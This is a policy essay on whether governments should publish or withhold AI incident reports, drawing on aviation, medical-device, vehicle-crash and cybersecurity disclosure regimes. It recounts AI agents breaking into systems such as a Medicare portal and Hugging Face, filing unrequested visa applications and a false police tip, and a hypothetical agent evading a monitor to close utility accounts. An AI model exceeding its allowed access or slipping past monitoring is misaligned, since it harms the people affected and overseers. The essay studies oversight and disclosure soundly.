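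Danish air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft flying too close together roughly tripled in the first year of a new reporting system, from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to a guide to reporting systems from GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. Controllers had already been reporting these serious events before the change. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but that comparison is less fair because most of the other reports concerned lesser events, many of a type that controllers hadn't previously reported. Again, the controllers had gained immunity and a legal duty to report at the same time.

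When the guide appeared, New Zealand's law made reporting compulsory, generally kept the reports out of prosecutions, and let people ask for their identities to stay confidential. People rarely asked, but the aviation regulator believed that many hesitated to report because aviation law still treated careless mistakes as offenses. This suggests that pilots worried more about punishment than about who would learn their names, though the evidence is the regulator's impression and not a measurement.

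An American case is stronger evidence against the usual prediction that publication reduces reporting. In early 2009, shortly after a collision with geese forced an airliner to land in the Hudson River, the FAA proposed keeping its wildlife-strike records from the public because it feared that airlines and airports would otherwise stop reporting strikes. The Transportation Department overruled the FAA and opened the database that April. A 2015 study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were being reported to the FAA.

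The collapse in bird-strike reporting that the FAA feared didn't happen, even though reporting was mostly voluntary throughout. But the Hudson landing had made people more alert to birds, which may have hidden a smaller drop. It is also easier to report a bird strike than to admit a mistake of your own, such as misreading an altimeter.

### What a quick confession leaves out

More reports are useful only if they explain what went wrong. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) describes a two-year study of an organization with 1,400 employees, 400 of them in front-line, safety-critical jobs. At first, employees reported incidents to their line managers, who typically reprimanded or retrained them. About six months in, the organization let them report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators.

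The number of reports rose, as expected. More surprisingly, employees under the old system had been quite willing to confess to an error instead of keeping silent out of fear. They did so because a quick confession closed the matter before anyone asked harder questions. One admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said the manager had encouraged this. Under the new system, reports covered the conditions behind an error, not only who had made it.

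Operators told the researchers they had become more willing to report mainly because they could now "make a difference", and less because they were free from punishment. The study covered one anonymous organization and had no comparison group. The reports also had new readers who understood the job, so the change can't be attributed to confidentiality alone. Still, a frontier developer could behave as the employees did under the old system. A short, accurate statement that an agent "exceeded its permissions", followed by a promise to retrain it, would satisfy SB 53 and discourage further questions.

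### Companies that have to report

Evidence about companies is scarcer than evidence about pilots, but more relevant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. Doctors and researchers can read such reports in MAUDE, a public database.

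For two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries that never appeared in MAUDE, its public database of medical device reports. It granted 108 exemptions allowing this between 1997 and 2019, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed the practice, which had kept at least 1.1 million reports out of MAUDE since 2016 alone. The FDA ended the program that June and put the old files online.

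KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the files, while other accounts give more than six million. RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* (2019) reports that manufacturers had sent about 600,000 summary reports, which covered about ten incidents each on average. The files included problems with surgical staplers and breast implants. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, had already found that implant makers were using summaries to conceal thousands of apparent injuries, and the FDA's disclosures raised that number to more than 350,000.

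Soon after the KFF story, the FDA began reviewing the safety of surgical staplers. It later tightened its oversight and sent doctors new advice on using them. Officials had the stapler reports all along, but surgeons did not, so a surgeon who searched MAUDE for a fault could easily have concluded that it was rare.

The case is strong evidence that secrecy can be harmful, but it doesn't show whether secrecy led to more reports. Manufacturers had to report faults both before and after 2019. The summaries were private and took much less work than individual reports, so manufacturers might have reported more for either reason. To find out, someone would need to compare how many faults the same manufacturers reported before and after the program ended, and allow for the extra paperwork.

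Automated vehicles are a closer parallel to frontier AI, because a few technology companies file most of the important reports. Wei and Heim cite them as an existing case of compulsory AI incident reporting in a single sector. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. A year later it began publishing the individual reports, which list the company, vehicle, city, month and severity of any injury.

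Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three things as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla routinely asked for this in the first years of the order, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made its narratives public. NHTSA has shown that a regulator can publish the company's name and the harm while withholding details that might help a rival. But when a company withholds the narrative, readers can't tell whether the software caused the crash or another driver ran into a parked car.

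NHTSA's crash-reporting order has been compulsory from the beginning and has never had a confidential period, so nobody can compare reporting with and without publication. In June 2025 NHTSA changed the rules in ways that make later comparisons harder. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and of minor automated-vehicle crashes that caused less than about $1,000 of damage. If the number of reports has fallen since then, the narrower rules would be the obvious explanation.

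A company may hide the worst part of an event even when the law requires a report, as one crash shows. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate agreement with the Justice Department it admitted filing a false report.

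Cruise was apparently less worried about publicity than about losing its permission to operate, which it could have lost even if crash reports were kept from the public. It knew that NHTSA published the reports, but a law firm it hired to investigate found that its employees hadn't mentioned the dragging in private meetings with officials either. They had tried to rely on a video to show it.

Companies also exploit loose definitions. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to Kesari (2023), as described by Wei and Heim. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers have answered NHTSA's requests for information with confusing language and denied that defects were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for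 the problem it had denied.

These companies had found ways to avoid reporting, and clearer rules made that harder. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to define "loss of control". Confidentiality wouldn't do much to increase reporting by a company that can persuade itself it has nothing to report.

### Publicity without punishment

The table sets out what changed in each case. In most of them, publicity changed together with something else or didn't change at all.

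| Case | Who reports | Publicity | Punishment | Legal duty to report | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1975–76 | Individuals | Little change | Similar waiver, but a recipient that can't punish | None | No fair comparison |
| Denmark, 1997–98 | Mainly pilots | Increased | Same law, but prosecutors could more easily see reports | None | Halved |
| Denmark, 2001 | Individuals | Reduced | Reduced | Introduced | Pilots' reports up by more than 75% |
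| US wildlife strikes, 2009 | Airlines, airports and pilots | Increased | No change | Mostly none | No collapse |
| US medical devices, 2019 | Companies | Increased | No change | Throughout | Unclear, because the form of reports changed |
| US automated vehicles, 2021–25 | Companies | High since 2022 | Penalties for failing to report | Throughout | No confidential period to compare |

Publicity was nearly the only thing that changed in just two cases, Denmark in 1997 and the American wildlife database in 2009, and they had opposite results. Danish pilots were reporting events that could incriminate them, while people rarely get into trouble for hitting a bird. The most likely explanation is that publicity deters people mainly when it exposes them to punishment. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation also fits New Zealand and the early history of ASRS.

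If that is right, governments could publish reports and limit punishment separately. American accident investigation works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but has no regulatory power, publishes reports that name the airline. Federal law bars people from using the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Wei and Heim think the board's independence makes companies more willing to take part, and taking part also gives them access to information about the accident.

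### From thousands of pilots to a few AI companies

Aviation is a poor precedent for keeping SB 53 reports secret, because its confidential reporting systems exclude the most serious events. If a pilot tells ASRS about an accident, NASA passes the report to the accident investigators with her name on it, and she loses her immunity. Denmark's immunity doesn't cover accidents either. California, by contrast, keeps reports of deaths and injuries confidential and collects very few reports of near misses, which get the strongest protections in aviation.

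Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would work for AI even as a near-miss system. AI developers compete more fiercely over technical secrets than airlines do, and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Their products can cause harm in almost any industry, so many more kinds of people would need to report. Several of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labor unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. The FAA has a close relationship with the airlines, and a similar relationship with AI developers could lead the regulator to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

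Confidentiality isn't always enough to get firms to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run the new system, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Pilots can report to ASRS just by filling in a form, whereas the rail system depends on each railroad deciding to take part.

The small number of frontier developers makes this problem worse. NASA still has tens of thousands of other pilots if one refuses to report, but if one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members stopped sharing its near misses, the rest would lose a large share of the incidents they could learn from. Each company can therefore credibly threaten to withdraw from a voluntary scheme that embarrasses it. Removing the company's name from its reports would give it limited protection, because a knowledgeable reader could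 often guess which of the few developers was involved.

ASRS might suit the companies' employees better than the companies. A Calder engineer who gave the agent too many permissions, and noticed before it did any damage, would be in much the same position as the pilot at the wrong altitude. A 2023 collection of writing on AI incident reporting by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues includes a similar proposal by the researcher Kris Shrishak. Reports of near misses would be voluntary and quick to file, and a trusted third party would remove identifying details before publishing them. Reporters would also get limited immunity from fines. The engineer would also need protection from Calder, which could fire her for revealing its secrets. The FAA never had to solve that problem for pilots who reported their own mistakes.

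Companies probably worry more about lawsuits than about newspaper stories. Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, and a physician risks a career while a company mostly risks money. Still, the physicians were asked about keeping reports out of court, which is a different protection from keeping them from the public.

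Publicity can't be completely separated from lawsuits, because Calder's customers could learn from even a few published facts that they have someone to sue. Calder might then prefer to report as little as possible, but it would be odd to count customers learning this as a failure of publication.

A more serious danger is that companies stop writing things down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect the records to be used in court. An AI developer that deleted its agent's logs every week could file honest reports, public or confidential, that explained nothing. Stein-Perlman and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to keep certain records, at least until a better reporting system exists. Such a rule would help both public and confidential reporting.

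There is little evidence that publishing the basic facts from compulsory reports of serious harm would make companies report much less often. Publication might make their descriptions vaguer, which strengthens the case for a mixed regime. The evidence for keeping reports confidential is much stronger for near misses, because companies can choose not to report them and outsiders may never find out.

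The new state laws could provide a better test than anything in aviation, because developers will generally have to report the same serious incident to California, New York and Illinois. If New York's officials choose to publish accounts of individual incidents, all three states could check whether the reports they receive afterward are shorter and vaguer.

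## What anonymized, aggregated and delayed releases can tell the public

Governments that worry about discouraging companies from reporting can remove names from incident reports, publish totals instead of individual accounts, or delay publication. Anonymity protects American pilots who report their mistakes because thousands of them file reports, and hardly anyone could guess which pilot misread an altimeter. But only a few companies train frontier models, so readers may be able to identify the company from any report detailed enough to be useful.

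Anonymized releases omit the names of the company, the product and the people, along with details that point to them, such as a town. Readers of aggregated releases learn how many agents escaped control, but not how any of them did it. Delayed releases can include the full account, and an engineer may learn as much from it a year later, but it comes too late for a customer who needs the company's name while the electricity is off.

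### How many companies there are to hide among

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one.

The number is probably higher now, but outsiders can only estimate it because most companies don't disclose how much computing power they use in training. Anthropic, which was not included in the January count, has published a compliance framework for SB 53 and calls itself a frontier developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected other major labs to cross the threshold soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts five to eight covered companies, but it also states that no current model meets the threshold, which contradicts the other counts.

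Judging from other lists, five to twelve covered companies seems a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, though a company can publish a policy without having trained a large enough model.

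The group may grow. The legal news site JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, but one company could train many of them. According to the text of the law on the legal research site CounselStack, SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Such reports would add to the yearly total, but they would come from the same companies.

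Leaving out a developer's name does little to hide its identity, even when the report could have come from any of twelve companies. Four well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to tell 16 companies apart, and three are enough for eight. A reader who learns that the developer sells agents to utilities, keeps its model weights private and released a model in the spring may be able to narrow the list to one or two companies.

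### Nine incidents in eight boxes

Suppose California's office reviews nine incidents in a year and sorts them by SB 53's four types and by whether they arose from the developer's internal use of the model or from external use. That makes eight cells, with an average of 1.1 incidents in each. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of incident | Internal use | External use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
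| Weights stolen, altered or accessed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk that came true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Deception of the developer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The single loss of control in external use is Calder's, in the version where a man who relied on a ventilator was injured. If the office published this table in full, it would be fairly informative, because it would show that most of the incidents happened inside the companies and that most of those involved deception. But publishing a count of one is risky, because anyone who already knows a little about the incident can recognize it.

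Statistical agencies often withhold any count below a set minimum, a practice called cell suppression. With a minimum of five, the office would have to blank out all eight cells. Even if the nine incidents were spread differently, it could publish at most one cell, because two cells of five would require ten incidents.

The office would also have to withhold some of the totals. If it published the total of nine incidents and the count of six internal ones, anyone could work out that three were external. The five deception cases meet the minimum, but publishing that count with the total would reveal that only four incidents fell outside that category, which is below the minimum. An office that applied the rule strictly could publish only the total of nine. The US Medicare agency withholds counts from 1 to 10, so under its rule the office would have to withhold that total too.

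Cell suppression, which withholds small counts, doesn't reliably protect companies that report incidents. In a table of patients, a count of five means each person has four others to hide among, but five incidents could all come from one company. Agencies that publish business statistics therefore check how many companies contributed to a figure and whether one of them accounts for most of it. If only two companies had filed reports, and one had filed six, it could subtract those from a published total of nine and learn that the other had filed three.

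### Adding noise

The office could instead add a random number to each cell and publish them all. The best-known version of this is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the office publishes. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero but occasionally much larger. In a table like this one, the probability density of adding an amount *x* is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), where a smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise and more privacy.

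With ε set to 1, adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any particular published table by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A reader therefore can't be confident that a given incident is in the table. But the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the average count in a cell.

After rounding, a cell with no incidents would show one or more about 30% of the time. The invented table has two empty cells for catastrophic risks that came true, so the office would have a roughly even chance of reporting a catastrophe that never happened. The published table would also omit the one real theft of weights about 30% of the time. Officials could warn readers about these errors, but a newspaper might leave the warning out of its headline.

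The overall total is more reliable. If the office adds noise to the total separately, the published total will be within three of the true figure 95% of the time, so readers would usually see a number between 6 and 12.

Even this noise protects only a single incident. To hide whether Calder had contributed any of its six incidents, at the same privacy setting, the office would need six times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. The published number would then be close to meaningless, since the true total is only nine. The Census Bureau could use a related method for the 2020 census because an error of a few people makes little difference to a county of 50,000.

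California's figures could become more useful if the state received more reports. The Governor of California has recommended broader incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent. With 80 reports a year, the average cell would hold ten reports, and an error of 1.4 from the added noise would be tolerable. But most of the 80 would probably still come from the same few companies, so hiding all of one company's reports would take much more noise.

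### One sentence and a news story

Officials who think the numbers give too little detail might add a short description of each incident. New York and Illinois allow this in their yearly reports. Suppose New York's office described Calder's incident like this: "An agent handling billing complaints for a utility exceeded its permissions and closed customers' accounts, and a person who relied on medical equipment was injured."

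The sentence omits the company, product, date and place. But a reader who searches the news for a power cut and a ventilator finds a local story about the injured man, which names the power company. A second search finds the power company's announcement, from the previous autumn, that it would use Calder-4 to clear its backlog. The reader has identified the developer in a few minutes without any special skill.

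News reports can help identify the people in anonymized records, even in a very large collection. Washington State used to sell a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state, without patients' names, for $50. In 2013 the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney compared it with 81 newspaper reports from 2011 about people who had gone to hospital, usually after an accident or an assault. Thirty-five reports, or 43%, matched exactly one record. A list of nine AI incidents, several of them already in the news, would be far easier to match.

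The office could publish only that an agent had exceeded its permissions and someone was hurt. That would protect Calder better, but it would give another utility no reason to check its own billing agent.

An employee may have more to fear from being identified than the company does. The Institute for Law & AI warns that developers can probably work out who made an anonymous internal complaint, especially if only some employees are allowed to use the channel. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid developers from trying. If a public summary included a detail that only three Calder engineers knew, Calder might suspect one of them of reporting it. Officials have good reason to leave out such details permanently.

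The reasons for hiding the company's name are weaker than those for hiding a patient's, and they don't last as long. Patients have a lifelong interest in medical privacy, but once developers have fixed the monitor, anonymity mostly protects Calder's reputation and its position in court. If a careful reader identifies Calder from a summary a year later, that may not harm the public.

### What readers keep and what they lose

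Anonymized, aggregated releases can still give the total number of incidents, but it is easy to read too much into that total. Suppose incidents happen independently at a steady average of 9 a year. Chance alone would produce a total between 4 and 15 in about 95% of years, so a rise from 9 to 14 would be weak evidence that the technology had become more dangerous. It would be weaker still if the number of covered companies had doubled.

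The total also leaves out events that don't meet the legal definition. The first yearly report may therefore omit the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which the state judged to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, and readers may conclude that 2026 had fewer incidents than it did.

The office can also report broad types of failure if it merges categories. It could say, for example, that developers' own monitoring missed the problem in six of the nine cases, without saying what kind of monitoring it was. Other developers would learn that monitors often fail, but not how to fix their own.

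The most useful figures might be those on how long developers took to notice incidents and whether they had repaired the faults. An office could publish the median detection time and the number of unrepaired faults without identifying anyone. It should be more careful with the longest detection time, because that describes a single incident.

California may not be able to calculate these figures, because the law's reporting form has a field for the date of an incident but not for the date of discovery or of any repair. Officials could estimate how long detection took, since developers must report within 15 days of discovery. If Calder filed on 24 March about an incident on 4 March, and met its deadline, it discovered the incident between 9 and 24 March, or 5 to 20 days after it happened. That range is too wide to show whether a company is getting faster at detection. The repair date can't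 be estimated from the form at all. Adding fields for the discovery and repair dates would fix both problems.

The yearly report leaves out the three facts the injured man needs most, which are the company, the product and the date. If officials publish the figure at all and he finds it, he will see one loss of control in external use, but he can't tell that it refers to him. He could still sue the power company, whose name is on his bill, but he might not know that an AI developer was involved. California generally gives an injured person two years to sue. If the agent cut off his electricity in March 2027, a report in January 2028 would arrive with 14 months left and wouldn't name Calder.

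If a customer discovers a problem and sues, other customers may not hear about it. Wei and Heim cite research showing that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public.

### Two working models of delay

A delayed release can include facts that anonymization and aggregation would remove. Governments and companies have tried delaying releases in two settings where publishing too early could help an attacker.

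Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since the 1980s, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker, even if no fix exists. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team usually waits 30 days after the release to publish the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the team allows the maker only seven days.

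In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that is close to a mixed regime. About a week after reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but keeps the flaw itself secret. Customers therefore learn early that a product has a problem, and everyone can see whether the maker meets the deadline.

The system works because the researcher can publish whether or not the maker agrees. In most frontier AI incidents, only the company that caused the problem knows about it, and no outsider is waiting to publish. A government would have to create the pressure to disclose through law.

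A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure covers the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its effects on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder repairs.

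The US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure for up to 30 days by telling the SEC in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the postponement by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. After those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC to delay disclosure further.

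The test in the Justice Department's guidelines is whether disclosure would be dangerous, not whether the attack was. This distinction is useful for AI because a terrible incident can be safe to describe, while a near miss that hurt nobody might reveal a method that works on every model.

Such a delay left AT&T's customers unaware of a risk to them in 2024. In April the company learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved postponements in May and June, and AT&T announced the theft on 12 July, twelve weeks after learning of it. There may have been good reasons to wait, but in the meantime customers had no particular reason to suspect a scammer who knew whom they had been calling.

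### What should start the clock

Reports can be published after a fixed period, once a flaw is repaired, or when an official decides. Each rule protects against a different problem, but all three give someone a way to delay publication.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of days | Nobody has to agree that the danger is over | A company can put off "discovering" the incident, so that the clock starts late |
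| Repair of the fault | An attacker gains less from the account | A company can leave a small part of the repair unfinished |
| An official's decision | Officials can consider dangers that no rule foresaw | Officials can keep renewing the delay to spare their agency or a favored company |

Delaying publication until the problem is repaired, which seems the most natural trigger, can reward a company for working slowly, because a developer that dreads publicity has a reason to leave the problem unfixed. The rule also has to specify whose repair counts. An account published on 20 March, when Calder patches its monitor, would expose the two other developers that license it.

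AI failures also may never be completely fixed. Wei and Heim note that developers can patch security flaws, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. Calder might retrain its agent and find that it now misuses a password once in 100,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a fix, and a legal dispute over it could last years.

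A combined rule would be harder to abuse. For example, the full account could come out 30 days after the last affected developer closed the gap or 90 days after discovery, whichever was sooner. An official who gave written reasons could postpone it by 30 days at a time, for up to 120 days in total. If the two other developers patched their monitors on 15 April, the public would read the account on 15 May. If one of them never did, it would come out on 7 June, or on 5 October if an official used every extension. A company could still claim to have discovered the incident late, so the law should also set a final deadline counted from the date of the incident.

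The drawback of the fixed deadline is that the account might appear while one developer is still exposed. But without the deadline, a careless developer could keep other developers' customers uninformed by doing nothing.

### A release in three stages

Since people need different facts at different times, a government could require three releases.

The people affected should hear about an incident first, within a few days. Calder doesn't know who the 3,100 customers whose accounts its agent closed are, so the power company should notify them. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product, in which 81% reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. The notice would tell customers that an AI agent had closed their accounts by mistake, when it happened, who made the agent, and how to get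 their service restored or claim compensation.

A notice sent so early will sometimes be wrong. The power company might blame the agent and later find that an employee had closed some of the accounts. People also stop reading warnings when they receive too many. And one of the 3,100 customers will probably post the letter online, so it should contain nothing that would help an attacker.

Within about 30 days, the government would publish a short summary naming the developer, the product and the organization that used it. The summary would also give the date, the harm and the general type of failure, and say whether the danger had passed. In Calder's case, readers would learn that a Calder-4 agent had wrongly closed 3,100 accounts on 4 March, that 40 homes had lost power and one person had been injured, and that Calder had noticed the problem on 9 March and patched its system on 20 March.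 The summary wouldn't mention the monitor, since two other developers might still be using unpatched copies of it. If naming the product alone would be dangerous, an official could withhold the name for a limited time, as the Attorney General can delay disclosure of a cyberattack.

This summary would give injured people and journalists most of what they need. Companies would probably resist this stage most, because it connects their name to the harm while customers are still angry, and lawsuits could follow. A company might respond by describing the incident to officials as vaguely as possible. Early summaries will also contain mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that developers file quickly and amend their reports later. Officials could correct the public version in the same way, but fewer people would read the correction.

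The full account would follow under the combined rule, explaining how the agent got past the monitor, why Calder took five days to notice, and what the three developers changed. The raw command log could stay confidential if it would still help someone attack another system. European officials will already have much of the material, because the EU's Code of Practice requires a root-cause analysis. California's "short and plain statement" wouldn't be enough, so the state would have to require a second, longer report.

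Someone also has to check each account for trade secrets, personal details and dangerous instructions. If that took one analyst six weeks, nine incidents would occupy one person for about a year, which a state can easily afford. Sixty incidents would need about seven analysts who understand both AI and security. The government might then reserve full accounts for incidents that caused serious harm or revealed a new kind of failure. In some older reporting systems, local bodies similarly handle the routine cases and, as Wei and Heim explain, pass on only the information that is useful more widely.

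Developers would have to prepare material for all three stages, possibly for several governments. Wei and Heim point to American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Governments could avoid such duplication by accepting one another's forms and publishing a single shared account.

For a few incidents, such as those involving pathogens, the last stage of release might never be safe. Officials could still publish the summary, say that they were withholding the full account, and give a date when they would reconsider.

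## How the incidents of 2026 came to be known

No government ran a staged release like that in 2026. When a company's model intruded on another organization, the company decided when to tell that organization. The public heard from whoever spoke first, whether the victim, the developer, a newspaper or a prime minister. For five incidents, enough dates are now public to check whether the people who needed private notice got it in time.

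The five incidents of 2026 mostly did not become known quickly, although secrecy wasn't always the reason. In at least two of them, the developer took longer to notice what its model had done than to tell anyone.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a web portal where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

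The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to the Associated Press story *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long*, published in Fortune (2026).

Many of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, arranges them into a timeline. A few other dates come from Guardian reporting relayed in *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents involving AI agents. All dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

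| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
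| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details, and OpenAI gives a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologizes and names four agencies | 102 |
| 23 November | The government tables almost 100 pages in parliament | 157 |

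Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in California. The email came 83 days after the breach, measured in a single time zone. Bot Mutiny counts 84 because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted anything, and it offered a briefing. Services Australia asked for more details eleven days after finding the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

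News also spread slowly inside the Australian government. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the email for nine days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Marles earlier in September, and Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach.

Albanese made the announcement in New York after speaking to Altman. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that a message to a generic address was unacceptable. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so by then officials had their own reasons to control the timing. Outsiders learned this only because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for the documents.

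### What a deadline would have changed

Counted from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline for a report would have fallen on 27 August, and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois on 15 August. OpenAI's email came 14 days after California's deadline and 26 days after the New York and Illinois deadline.

None of these deadlines applied to the breach. It didn't count as a loss of control under SB 53 because nobody was hurt, and the New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force. Australia was still planning its own rule in November, when the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

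If the American deadlines had applied, OpenAI would have reported to state officials in the United States. California's law wouldn't have required those officials to pass the warning to the Australian government, or required OpenAI to contact Services Australia.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't shorten the time before discovery. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would still have heard 57 days after the breach. OpenAI found the intrusion only while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and urgently alerted staff. If that is true, better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than any reporting deadline.

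### Four other incidents

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed. The other four incidents differed in where the time went.

| Incident | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–12 July | July | Hugging Face announced the hack before OpenAI did | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; date unclear | July, by Hugging Face and five days later by OpenAI; outside investigation on 26 August |
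| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | Anthropic told the US government itself; date unclear | Same notice | 9 October, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Same notice, to a city police force | 9 October, by Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini gets into three companies' websites | May | Possibly July | Unclear | Unclear | 19 September, after a newspaper asked |

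Hoefer points out that the Philadelphia tip involves at least three separate delays: how long a developer takes to notice an incident, how long it takes to tell the people affected, and how long the public waits to find out. A company can do well on one and badly on the others.

Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for information about an unsolved killing, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Anthropic took 65 to 74 days to notice the false tip, but then told the police within about two weeks and published its account on 9 October, 83 days after the tip.

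The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", though they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them objecting to the tip itself because such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". An earlier private report would have been useful to the police, but the victim's relatives might have needed a public one, since they could reasonably want to know whether a tip in the file came from an AI.

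The visa applications probably went unnoticed for longer. The model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). At least 131 days passed between the May application and the published account. If Anthropic had noticed the May application promptly, it might have prevented the other 19. After both episodes, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

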